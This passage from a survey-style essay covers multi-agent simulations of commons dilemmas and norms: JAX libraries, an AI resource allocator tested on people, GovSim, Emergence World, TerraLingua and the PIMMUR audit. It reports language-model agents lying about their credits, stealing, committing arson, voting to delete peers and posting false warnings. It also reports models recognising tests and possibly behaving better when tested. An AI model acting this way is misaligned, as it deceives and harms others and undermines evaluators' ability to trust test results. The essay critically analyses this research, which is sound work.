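| Episode length | A few dozen steps | Thousands of steps | More compute, and consequences that arrive late |
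| Actions | One number | Walking, carrying, trading, punishing | Agents seldom find useful sequences by chance |
| Institution | Automatic and always right | Run by agents that can err or cheat | More learners that must adapt to one another |
| Behaviour | Maximises a reward the designer wrote | Matches records of real people | Experiments with people |

Seven agents with eight actions each have 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, possible joint actions at every step, compared with 64 for two agents. Simulating them can still be fast. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a library of nine social dilemmas, most of them adapted from Melting Pot, runs its open version of Commons Harvest at about 790,000 steps per second with seven agents and 780,000 with twenty. Learning is the slow part. *JaxMARL* (Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) explains that multi-agent experiments are slow because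 several agents have to train at once, and because agents need more experience when the environment is non-stationary and partially observed.

Restricting an agent's view doesn't guarantee that it needs to look at its surroundings or remember what it has seen. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular benchmark, is partially observable, yet Rutherford and colleagues point out that on many of its maps a policy can win a fair share of battles using only the time step and the agent's ID number. The battles contain so little randomness that a memorised sequence of moves works. A designer who wants to study agents with limited information therefore also needs to vary the world between episodes.

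Longer episodes give resources time to run out and reputations time to form, but agents may ignore the extra time. The SocialJax settings for Clean Up use 1,000-step episodes and a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount factor, a reward of 1 counts for 0.37 if it is 100 steps away and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps away. Doubling the episode length would double the computation per episode and hardly change the agents' objective.

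A larger set of actions makes exploration harder. An agent acting at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of performing a particular five-step sequence if it has four actions to choose from, and a 1 in 32,768 chance if it has eight. Making an institution more realistic can add another learner to the environment. A court with access to the simulator's records needs no training, but a judge that has to learn from evidence faces defendants that are learning to mislead it. Each has to keep adapting to the other, as the planner and workers did in the AI Economist.

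Each realistic part also adds a possible cause of the agents' behavior. If each of the six parts can be either simple or realistic, the environment has 64 possible versions. Training each version ten times would take 640 runs, which few university groups could have afforded until recently.

### Running thousands of copies at once

Traditionally, an environment runs on a computer's main processor while the neural networks train on a graphics processor, and the program keeps copying data between the two. JAX, a library from Google, lets researchers write an environment in Python and run it on the graphics processor alongside the networks. It can also convert a program that simulates one world into one that simulates thousands at once. JaxMARL and SocialJax rebuild existing environments in JAX. The table shows their speeds, in steps per second, when agents act at random.

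| Environment | Original, one copy | JAX, one copy | JAX, many copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game (JaxMARL) | 20,000 | 4,700 | 40 million (10,000 copies) |
| Commons Harvest, open (SocialJax) | 3,700 | 1,200 | 790,000 (4,096 copies) |
| Clean Up (SocialJax) | 2,700 | 1,100 | 610,000 (4,096 copies) |

A single copy of these environments runs slower in JAX than in the original version, so the speed-up comes entirely from running many copies at once. Rutherford and colleagues measured training speed-ups of about 14 times for one run on a simple physics task and up to 12,500 times per run when they trained many agents in parallel. With another algorithm, they completed 1,024 training runs in 198 seconds, while a single run took 70 minutes with an older library.

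Guo and colleagues report that SocialJax runs a billion training steps of Coins, a two-player dilemma, in three hours. From the speed of two common libraries running the Melting Pot version on the same machine, they estimate that those would take about 150 and 1,300 hours. The comparison is also uneven because Melting Pot typically shows an agent an image of 88 by 88 pixels, while SocialJax gives it an 11 by 11 grid of numbers identifying the object in each square. The grid saves computing because the agent doesn't have to learn to recognise an apple, a skill that matters little for a study of sharing.

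Other simplifications have more effect on the social behavior an environment can model. JAX needs data structures of a fixed size, so the number of agents can't change during an episode. An agent that leaves early has to keep sending dummy actions, and the designer has to reserve places for agents that might join later. This is awkward for a model with births, deaths or migration, such as Sugarscape. JaxMARL also includes STORM, a set of small dilemmas inspired by Melting Pot. STORM's maps have no walls and are 8 by 8 squares, while Melting Pot's are typically 23 by 15. Walls can matter, since their position determined which agents became rich in the 2017 version of Commons Harvest.

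The extra speed lets researchers test such details instead of guessing. Guo and colleagues varied how much agents care about one another in all nine environments. At a ratio of 0.5, an agent values another agent's reward half as much as its own. With seven agents, each therefore keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others. The table shows the average returns for three of the environments.

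| Ratio | 0 (selfish) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 (fully shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Commons Harvest, closed rooms | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 |

Sharing everything wasn't best in Clean Up, probably because it hides each agent's contribution, as it did in Melting Pot. In Commons Harvest, a ratio of 0.25 achieved almost nothing on the open map but nearly tripled the return on the map with rooms. The layout therefore changed how much concern for others the group needed. An experiment on only one map would have missed this, and such narrow tests are common. Rutherford and colleagues cite a review of 75 multi-agent learning papers, half of which used a single environment and another 30% of which used two.

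### Commons Harvest with two agents and one tree

Some simplifications save training steps as well as computing time. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) looks for rewards that help a group survive shocks, such as a sudden loss of apples. Its version of Commons Harvest is an 8 by 8 grid with one tree of 16 apples and two agents that see everything, whereas the SocialJax version has several patches of apples and seven agents with a limited view. In both, apples grow back faster when more of them remain.

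First, they recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random, with a shock halfway through each. They scored every episode on how much each agent ate, how many apples remained, how equal the shares were and how long agents went without food. Each score was relative to an episode without the shock. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, so a single low score reduces it sharply. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3. As in MARP, a program then learned a reward function from comparisons between episodes.

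The small world made it practical to compare 27 ways of learning the reward. The researchers trained agents for 500,000 steps each time, whereas the SocialJax settings for Clean Up use 300 million. Full observation was necessary as well as convenient, because calculating the score requires information about the whole map. The results were also fairly easy to interpret. The best reward function used six hand-chosen quantities, including the number of apples left, each agent's distance from the nearest apple and the difference between those distances. Its weights suggest that it rewards agents for staying near plentiful apples. Several of the other learned rewards produced high resilience scores only because the agents ate very little.

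The researchers gave each agent this learned reward plus a reward for its own apples, then tested the trained agents in 500 longer episodes with three different shocks. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes, and they ate more in total than agents trained in the usual way. One agent tended to roam while the other stayed near the right-hand edge. They scored significantly higher on resilience than agents trained with PPO on their own apples alone, but not significantly higher than agents trained with QMIX, an algorithm for teams.

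These results show that the method can find a useful reward, but a world of two agents that see everything lacks several features of a real commons. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues don't discuss three of these, which matter most for norms:

- **Anonymity.** If an apple is missing and one agent didn't take it, the other one did. With seven agents and a limited view, there may be six suspects.
- **Crowds.** In the five-harvester orchard, overharvesting earns 6 and costs every harvester 2. With only two harvesters, both could overharvest and finish with 6 − 2 − 2 = 2 each, which is better than restraint, so there is no dilemma. If the two instead shared the whole damage of 10, the dilemma would survive, but the gain from cheating alone would fall from 4 to 1.
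- **Third parties.** A victim can retaliate, but no bystander can punish an offence against someone else, spread news of it or leave the watching to others. The orchard needed two watchers to deter one cheat, which is impossible in a group of two.

*Modeling Human Reputation-seeking Behavior In A Spatio-temporally Complex Public Good Provision Game* reports that groups of people in experiments behaved differently when they were identifiable than when they were anonymous, and that reputation-seeking learning agents showed the same difference. A designer who shrinks an environment should therefore at least redraw its Schelling diagram, and should not use a two-player version to study how a community enforces its rules.

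Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also tried a larger world, with four agents and three trees on a 16 by 16 grid. Agents with the learned reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for ordinary PPO, and they gathered more apples, but the difference in resilience was no longer statistically significant. This version brings back bystanders, but offenders cannot hide because agents still see everything.

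### Starting simple or starting descriptive

Social scientists have argued for decades about how realistic simulations should be. *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Axelrod, 2005) defends the army slogan "keep it simple, stupid". When a simulation produces a surprising result, it helps if researchers and readers, who have limited mental capacity, can understand everything that went into it. Simple models are also easier to reproduce. Axelrod's example is Thomas Schelling's model, in which a family moves only if more than a third of its neighbours belong to a different group. Strongly segregated neighbourhoods form even though every family is fairly tolerant. The rule is so simple that the result can't be attributed to an overlooked detail.

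Mistakes are also harder to find in complicated models. One of Axelrod's results was so counterintuitive that it took several weeks to find out whether it came from the model or from a programming error. *Unlocking complexity* describes a family of models so hard to test, debug and calibrate that few people could trust them as a basis for policy.

The opposing slogan is "keep it descriptive, stupid". Its supporters start with the model that corresponds most directly to the real situation, drawing on all the available evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion. They simplify only when the evidence shows that a detail doesn't matter. For instance, they would include neighbours' influence on one another in a model of household water use from the start if residents and water companies describe it. The best argument for this approach is that modellers who leave something out at first may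 never learn that it was important. *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding* (Edmonds, 2023) questions the assumption that there is always a model simple enough to understand and good enough to be useful. For some phenomena, an adequate model may be too complex for its author to understand fully.

The two sides disagree less when they have the same purpose in mind. Axelrod accepts that a simulation meant to forecast interest rates or train a tanker crew has to be accurate, even if it becomes complicated. According to Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013), ecologists similarly distinguish "strategic" models, which are as simple as possible to reveal general explanations, from "tactical" ones, which predict particular systems.

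Axelrod's argument for simplicity is stronger when agents learn. Schelling's families follow an explicit rule, but a trained agent's rule is spread over the weights of a neural network, which makes it hard to understand even in a simple environment. Fruit Market, however, supports starting with a more descriptive environment, because its hunger penalty was essential only while farmers could harvest both kinds of fruit. A designer who starts with a bare environment and adds one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on two features together.

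A reasonable compromise is to start with the simplest environment that contains the conflict being studied, then add the missing features before claiming that the result applies to real groups. Axelrod recommends several dozen runs with the same settings and different random seeds to see which results are typical. This used to take a lot of computing time for learning agents, but libraries such as JaxMARL make it practical.

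### When people respond to the new rule

An environment can closely match the available data and still mispredict the effects of a new policy, because people may change their behavior in response (the Lucas critique). Suppose an official shares out a common fund equally every round, people return 40% of what they receive, and the returned money grows by 40%. The fund shrinks to 0.4 × 1.4 = 56% of its size each round. A researcher builds simulated people that always return 40% and uses them to test a rule that gives more next round to those who return more. The simulated fund still collapses, so the researcher rejects the rule. But real people might respond to the incentive by returning 72%, which would keep the fund stable.

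Adding more agents or a more detailed map would not solve this problem. One solution is to let agents relearn under each new rule, as the AI Economist does, but their responses then depend on goals the designer has assumed. Another is to observe people under many different rules and train simulated people on all the records. This second approach requires few assumptions about goals, but the imitation may fail under a rule unlike any in the records, and the only way to find out whether it does is to try the new rule on real people.

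### A resource allocator tested on people

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) runs this test with a game that has almost no physical detail. Four players depend on a pool that holds up to 200 units. Each round, an allocator divides units among the players, and each player chooses how many to keep and returns the rest. Returned units grow by 40%. If everyone keeps 29%, the pool lasts indefinitely, because 71% × 1.4 is about 1. A player who keeps more earns more in the short run, but the pool shrinks.

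The researchers compared several rules for dividing the pool. Equal sharing gives free riders as much as everyone else. Proportional sharing bases each player's share on what that player returned in the previous round, so a player who returns nothing gets nothing, has nothing to return, and is permanently excluded. A mixed rule averages the two.

To train an AI allocator, the researchers first recorded 537 games with real people. They used these records to train neural networks, called behavioural clones, to imitate the players. The allocator then learned by trial and error with groups of clones, and its reward was the total that the players kept over 40 rounds. Finally, 160 new groups of four people played, with 40 groups under each rule.

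| Allocation rule | Games in which the pool lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active at the end of those games | Inequality (Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Mixed | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Proportional | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| AI allocator | 65% | All four in 55% of them | Just over 0.2 |

Players under the AI allocator kept about two and a half times as much in total as players under proportional sharing, the best of the other three methods. Equal sharing had low inequality mainly because there was little to share. The AI allocator typically excluded a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds and then made a generous offer to bring the player back. It also shared more equally when the pool was large.

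Koster and colleagues turned the AI allocator's behaviour into an understandable rule. It mixes equal and proportional sharing, with a weight of (pool/200)²² on equal sharing. Sharing is equal when the pool is full at 200 units, but the weight falls to 0.32 at 190 units and is practically zero at 150. In a second experiment, the rule did about as well as the AI allocator in total and produced less inequality.

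The second experiment is also better evidence against the Lucas critique than the first. The clones' training records included 234 games under an early prototype of the AI allocator, so its style was not entirely new to them. The records included no games under the simple rule, yet simulations with the clones correctly predicted that it would perform about as well as the AI. But the simple rule mixed two familiar kinds of sharing, so the result doesn't show that such simulations could predict responses to a completely different rule.

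In a third experiment, the researchers retrained the clones on 990 games and used them to train a new allocator. With 80 groups per rule, the new allocator produced a somewhat larger total than the simple rule, but with more inequality. Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but described only the AI allocator's goal.

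People might also learn to exploit an allocator. In a fourth experiment, 80 groups played three games in a row, under either the new AI allocator or proportional sharing. Players' total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the AI allocator and fell under proportional sharing. The rise is the opposite of what exploitation would produce, though three games are a short time compared with the years people have to find loopholes in a tax system.

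Human-like behaviour took a lot of data to obtain, even for a game in which each person makes one choice per round. The final dataset covers 4,952 participants, all recruited online in the UK and the US. The game also differs from an ordinary commons because the allocator limits what each player can take from the pool, and nobody can steal. Players can't talk, vote or punish one another, so the experiments don't show whether a central allocator would still help a group that could make and enforce its own rules.

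## What do language-model agents add, and can their societies be trusted as models?

Agents built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can talk, vote and punish one another from the start, unlike the players in Koster and colleagues' experiments. They have learned from human writing how promises, meetings and laws work, so designers can build much richer social worlds than before. But the results are harder to interpret, because an agent that obeys a law may be responding to the penalty or just reproducing how citizens behave in its training text.

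### Agents that already know about norms

Agents trained from scratch in Commons Harvest needed hundreds of episodes just to become good at finding apples. A language model has learned about overharvesting from its training text before it makes its first move. The designer writes a prompt that describes the world, the agent's role and its goal. At each turn, a program adds recent events and the agent's memories to the prompt, the model writes what the agent says or does, and the program carries it out.

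The language model usually stays the same throughout the run, so the agent's behaviour changes only when the text it reads changes, and a reward has no direct effect on it. In the five-harvester orchard, a tax of more than 5 on overharvesting gradually changes a trained harvester's policy, even if the harvester cannot observe the tax rate. A language-model harvester responds only if the prompt mentions the tax or the agent notices its score falling, and only if it gives weight to its score. It might also avoid overharvesting without a tax, because its developers trained it to be considerate. An experiment would then find that the tax has no effect, although the same tax might work well on harvesters that are tempted to overharvest.

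Schelling diagrams are also less useful for predicting how such a group will end up behaving. Independent learners tend to move towards whatever gives them more reward, but a language-model agent can keep doing something that lowers its reward, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it went on cleaning the river in OpenCleanup.

### Concordia and GovSim

In a grid world, a programmer has to write code for every action an agent can take. Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, uses another language model for much of this work. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space using Concordia*. An agent states in ordinary language what it is trying to do, such as swapping two fish for a neighbour's net. A "game master", named after the referee in tabletop role-playing games, decides whether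 the attempt succeeds, describes what happens and determines what each agent observes. Ordinary code can track quantities such as money, so that an agent can't spend coins it doesn't have.

The game master replaces part of a Markov game's transition function, which adds a source of error. A theft may fail because the designer placed a guard there, or because the game master learned from stories in which thieves get caught. A designer who wants to study theft should use code to determine whether it succeeds.

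Agents in Concordia can choose their actions by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like them does in such a situation. These questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people often do what seems appropriate instead of calculating what would benefit them. This is a plausible account of people, but an experiment that used such agents to study whether norms emerge would start with agents already looking for a norm to follow. Even with this advantage, agents in the Concordia contest did not cooperate reliably, particularly when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm.

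*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a set of three shared-resource games in which agents can talk to each other. In the fishing game, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then learn what the others caught and discuss it, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The other games involve a pasture and a river that factories pollute.

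In a simulation by Piatti and colleagues, five language-model agents share a lake that starts with 100 tons of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double. Each agent can catch 10 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each catches 12, the lake falls to 40 tons and recovers only to 80. The next month's catch leaves 20, which double to 40, too few for the agents to catch 60 tons again in the third month. A group survives if its resource lasts 12 months. With most of the models tested, the resource ran out sooner, and even the best model had a survival rate below 54%. Groups did better when they could talk, and when the prompt asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

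Those models are now several generations old, so their scores don't show how current models would perform. Much newer models still exhausted the commons in OpenHarvest, but they were given a selfish goal and couldn't communicate, so that result doesn't settle whether they would sustain the fish stock in GovSim's lake.

### Emergence World: five towns with the same laws

GovSim isolates one decision, whereas *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) simulates a town with more than 40 locations, New York's real weather and news, and over 120 actions, from writing a blog post to burning down a building. Ten agents live there for 15 days. Each has a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator, and keeps a record of events, a diary and notes on its relationships. Agents constantly lose energy and die if their energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents can earn by presenting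 their achievements and winning the others' votes.

The laws prohibit theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the program lets agents break them. Agents can file complaints at the police station and propose new laws at the town hall. If 70% of the votes are in favour, an administrator program carries out the proposal, even when it calls for deleting an agent.

The researchers ran five towns that differed only in the model behind the agents. Four each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. The table combines their results with the crime counts in Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. A crime is a successful punch, theft or arson attack.

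| Town | Crimes | Survivors | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, after about four days | On a few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, within seven days | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | The most of any town, with approval near 55% | 15 |

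The crime totals depend on how long the agents lived. The ten Gemini agents lived for 15 days, or 150 agent-days, and committed about 4.6 crimes per agent per day. The Grok town lasted at most 40 agent-days, so its rate was at least 4.6. Agents in the two towns therefore committed crimes about equally often, and the Gemini total is larger because its agents lived longer. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but its agents did too little even to survive, so the low count isn't evidence of good order.

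Claude's town had no crimes, but it had the most confirmed lies. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to flag possible deception and checked its flags against the town's records. They confirmed 18 cases in the Claude town and four in the Grok town. Most of the Claude cases were agents that begged for credits by claiming to have none when their accounts held some. Per agent-day, the rates are again similar, at 0.12 for Claude and at least 0.10 for Grok. Voting in Claude's town was also nearly unanimous, even though the prompt told agents not to vote for everything.

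### What the towns can and can't show

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration several times and the broad outcomes were consistent, but it doesn't say how many times, and its figures come from one representative run per town. The ten agents in a town aren't ten independent tests, because one arson attack can start a feud that involves everyone. For statistical purposes, each model therefore has one published result. Akkil and colleagues accordingly don't claim to show which model is best, and they note that they chose cheap versions over flagships.

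One run is weak evidence even for a striking outcome. If a town survives its only run, that result is still compatible, at the conventional 5% level, with a true collapse rate as high as 95%. If ten towns in a row survive, the highest compatible rate falls to 26%.

Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) lists seven single-model towns and one mixed town in a follow-up with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. Chance is a less likely explanation now that a later version of Grok has had the same outcome, though both versions ran under similar rules.

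The study's most quoted conclusion, that safety depends on an agent's neighbours as well as its model, comes from the mixed town. Emergence AI reports that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, took up intimidation and theft when they lived with agents running on other models. The breakdown by Akkil and colleagues shows that there is little evidence for this. One of the two Claude agents threw one punch and committed two thefts, and the other committed no crimes. Together they took 8,168 actions, so their crime rate was 0.04%.

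Grok's change was larger and in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of its agents' actions in the Grok town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Better-behaved neighbours could explain this, but so could the roles, since only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town. Agents with the same model also differed widely. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in this breakdown, while the third Gemini agent committed three. (The company's total for the mixed town is 352, perhaps because the two documents describe different runs or count differently.)

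Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation is that seven of them had died, including Mira, one of the two main offenders, which had cast the deciding vote for its own deletion.

The prompts also encouraged some of the conflict. Every agent had a need called Influence, and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, but also said that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's was to take what it could. The crime counts therefore partly measure how each model handles contradictory instructions. That is useful to know about a model, but the counts don't show that violence would arise if the prompts hadn't suggested it.

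The study's biggest limitation for designing institutions is that all five towns had the same laws, so it can't show whether a police force with real powers or a lower voting threshold would have saved the Grok town. The Claude town couldn't have shown whether punishment deters crime either, because nobody there committed any.

The follow-up did vary the agents' circumstances during the run. Qubit describes a phishing campaign on day four, a false announcement on day ten that human lawmakers planned to shut down AI systems including the town, and a search tool on day thirteen that exposed private diaries. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports that agents accepted false information from one another without checking it and voted to delete one of their number. Such attacks test a community's defences well, but to measure their effect,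 a designer also needs identical towns that are not attacked, because agents' behaviour changes over two weeks anyway.

### TerraLingua: agents that die and objects that last

In Emergence World, the original agents are meant to last the whole run. In TerraLingua, described in Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), agents have limited lifespans and know it. They move around a grid, collect energy and talk only to those nearby. They can also leave behind written objects, called artefacts, which later agents can find, use and change.

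This design suits research on institutions, which by definition have to last. If a rule exists only in the memories of ten agents that never leave, researchers can't tell whether it is an institution or just the agents' habit. In TerraLingua, a rule has to survive the loss of the agents that made it. In one run, an agent left a "Command Beacon" ordering everyone to report to a certain square. Other agents replied with a "Freedom Manifesto" that rejected mandates. Another agent posted a false warning about food to keep rivals away from it.

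The artefacts are text, so an order has no force unless other agents choose to follow it. A designer could use this to study how a classification institution gains authority, which the altar in *Altared Environments* has from the start. Cognizant's examples show that agents wrote orders and objections, but not how often other agents complied or whether any rule outlasted its author.

Some dying agents left farewell messages or gave away their last energy. Cognizant points out that the system didn't require this and that the messages had no direct survival value. But language models are trained on text that includes many last words, and these agents had information that they could die. One would expect them to write farewells whether or not anything in the simulated society led to it.

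### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) examined how common this problem is across 576 simulation studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. It assessed the studies against six criteria, whose initials form the name PIMMUR. The table shows the percentage of studies that met each criterion, with separate figures for 28 studies of public goods and shared resources and 27 studies of how norms, institutions and culture emerge.

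| Criterion | What it requires | All studies | Commons games | Norms and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85.4% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% | 96.4% | 88.9% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | 83.5% | 95.5% | 81.0% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% | 57.9% | 60.0% |
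| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% | 29.6% | 24.0% |

91.1% of the studies failed at least one criterion, and only 14 met all six. The rest didn't report enough to judge. The auditors calculated each percentage without the studies that lacked the relevant information, so some percentages are based on few studies. The 10.5% for commons games, for example, works out to two studies out of 19.

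To test unawareness, the auditors showed each study's instructions to six recent language models and asked them to infer the purpose of the simulation. They were right in 65.2% of cases. In a smaller pilot with older models, the figure was 50.8%, so the problem may be growing as models improve. Commons games are especially easy to recognise because they appear in many textbooks. An agent in GovSim may have read about the tragedy of the commons, Ostrom's principles and the recommended solution. Human subjects can have the same problem. The audit cites a study in which economics students were more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts.

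An agent that recognises an experiment when asked about it may not act differently because of it. The audit has direct evidence of changed behaviour in only a few experiments, which it reran.

The auditors also had the six models check each prompt for unnecessary steering, and the models flagged 50.6% of prompts on average. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because one model flagged 72% and another 27%. The models agreed moderately with human judges on 33 simulations, with an average score of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They also tended to flag personality descriptions that human experts considered legitimate. The profile criterion, by contrast, is lenient, since giving agents different occupations is enough to pass.

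The reruns are stronger evidence, because they changed the setup and measured what happened.

| Reported behaviour | What the auditors changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news wins over many agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Groups of three settle into "balanced" friendships and enmities | Agents inferred relationships from conversation, not labels | Balanced groups fell from 61% to 34% |
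| A message stays accurate along a chain of 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be as accurate as possible | The message changed faster |
| Agents follow the majority | Agents heard opinions in a discussion instead of reading a tally | Agents switched answers less often |
| A few agents gain most of the friends | Agents met and talked instead of seeing friend counts | The pattern remained |

In the second row, a group counts as balanced if all three agents are friends, if all three are enemies, or if two friends share an enemy. If relationships are mutual and a coin toss decides each one, five of the eight possible combinations are balanced, or 62.5%. The original 61% is about what chance would produce, so it was weak evidence of balance even before the rerun. The rerun's 34% is well below chance, which suggests a different tendency. Agents that befriended two mutual enemies usually stayed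 friends with both, which is the unbalanced pattern. The auditors also found that hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the balanced share by 26 percentage points, whereas requiring interaction alone made almost no difference.

The auditors chose the five experiments because each broke the rule on steering or the rule on awareness, claimed to resemble human behaviour and had complete code. Four of the five results changed, which shows that one sentence in a prompt can produce much of a "social" effect. Because of how the experiments were chosen, this doesn't mean that 80% of the field is wrong.

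### Which uses survive

The audit applies to claims that human social behaviour arises by itself among language models, and it is most damaging to claims that a simulation shows how people would respond to something. A designer who wants to know whether real fishers would accept a quota learns little from agents that can identify the fishing game and give the recommended answer. The same goes for forecasts of taxpayers' reactions from a system such as LLM Economist, unless the simulated reactions match those of real people. Koster and colleagues met a much higher standard by testing their allocation rules on real people.

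*The PIMMUR Principles* exempts studies of how groups of machines behave, whether or not people would do the same. Emergence World is mainly this kind of study. Its prompt tells agents that they are AI agents in an "agent civilization" and which model they run on. If companies deploy groups of Claude or Gemini agents, it matters whether the agents cheat one another, even if no human town would.

Two of the criteria, minimal control and unawareness, are still relevant to such studies, though. If the prompt suggests punching people, a high crime count is weak evidence of how agents would behave without that suggestion. If agents recognise a test of honesty, they may be more honest in it than they would be at work. Open-ended towns meet the unawareness criterion more often than commons games do, and their prompts are the bigger concern. Of the ten open-ended town studies in the audit, 87.5%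 of those assessed met the unawareness criterion, compared with 37.5% for minimal control.

Researchers can also give agents a trait on purpose. Under the audit, a study of how selfish people play a public goods game may instruct its agents to be selfish. The study may then report what selfish agents do under a rule, but not that selfishness emerged.

### Designing a better town

To test whether graduated fines reduce theft among language-model agents in a town like Emergence World, a designer would have to vary the laws and keep the model the same, the reverse of what the original study did. Some towns would have graduated fines, some a flat fine and some none. Theft also has to be common enough without fines for a reduction to be visible, which a pilot run could check. If theft is too rare, making resources scarcer would be a better way to create temptation than a prompt that recommends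 stealing.

The designer should then go through the prompt and delete every sentence that might affect theft and that the program doesn't need to run. If a doubtful sentence seems necessary, running the town with and without it shows how much it matters. The designer can also reverse the sentence, as the auditors did for fake news. In Emergence World, the obvious candidate is the line that offers Influence for punching.

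Next, the designer should give the instructions to a separate copy of the model and ask what the experiment tests. If the answer is "graduated sanctions", the designer can change the setting or make agents discover the fines from experience, as they do with some of the rules in OpenSocialJax. Such disguises may stop working as models improve. For some questions, the audit suggests instead using models trained only on old texts, which can't contain later experiments.

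Outcomes should be measured from the simulator's records, not from what agents say. In the mixed town, a language model checking for deception flagged 28 cases, but the records confirmed only 12. Seven were false alarms, including accurate reports of theft and arson, and nobody could check the other nine. Agents' messages may also become harder to read during a run. In the follow-up to Emergence World, according to *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the agents running on GPT-5.5 began to drop grammar and shorten their messages.

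The towns also need repeating, which is expensive with language models. The follow-up made more than 850,000 model calls in 16 days. SocialJax simulates about that many steps of Commons Harvest in a little over a second, though with agents acting at random. Fewer actions and shorter runs would help. Akkil and colleagues found that their towns had clearly diverged within the first week, so stopping on day seven would allow about twice as many towns for the same number of calls. A few should still run longer, in case agents take more than a week to learn how to avoid the fines.

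If the designer also wants to mix models, every model should take every role. With four models, this requires four towns. In the first, the designer assigns models to the ten roles in any order, and in each later town replaces every model with the next one on a fixed list. Flora's role would then go to Gemini in one town and to Claude, Grok and GPT in the others, which would help show whether the model or the role caused the crimes in the original mixed town.

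## Should norms be written into the environment or left to emerge?

The designers of Emergence World wrote the towns' laws and let the agents decide whether to obey them. A designer can also write no laws and see whether the agents develop their own. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) calls the first approach prescriptive, meaning that someone outside the group defines the norms and imposes them on the agents. It calls the second emergent, meaning that norms arise from repeated interaction without central design or enforcement.

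A designer can write a single rule into the environment and measure how agents learn to enforce and obey it, but that experiment can't show how the rule would arise. Researchers can study this by leaving norms to emerge, but a norm may never appear, and if one does, they have to infer what it is from the agents' behaviour. Many designs combine the two approaches. A norm needs content (which acts count as violations), someone to enforce it and a motive to obey, and a designer can supply some of these and leave the agents to develop the rest.

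### Silly rules as a source of information

Some of the most detailed work on supplied norms concerns silly rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) takes an example from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil whose men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They keep the arrows warm in smoke for no apparent practical reason. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows much longer and decorates them with bright feathers.

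To find out what a group might gain from such rules, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 agents that rely on their own members to punish violations. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider decides whether to break a rule. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations they witness and give up a small amount of reward in every interaction to signal this. The outsider obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. The victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 when the outsider breaks it, while silly rules don't affect the victim's reward. Members can leave the group before any interaction, after which they receive 0.

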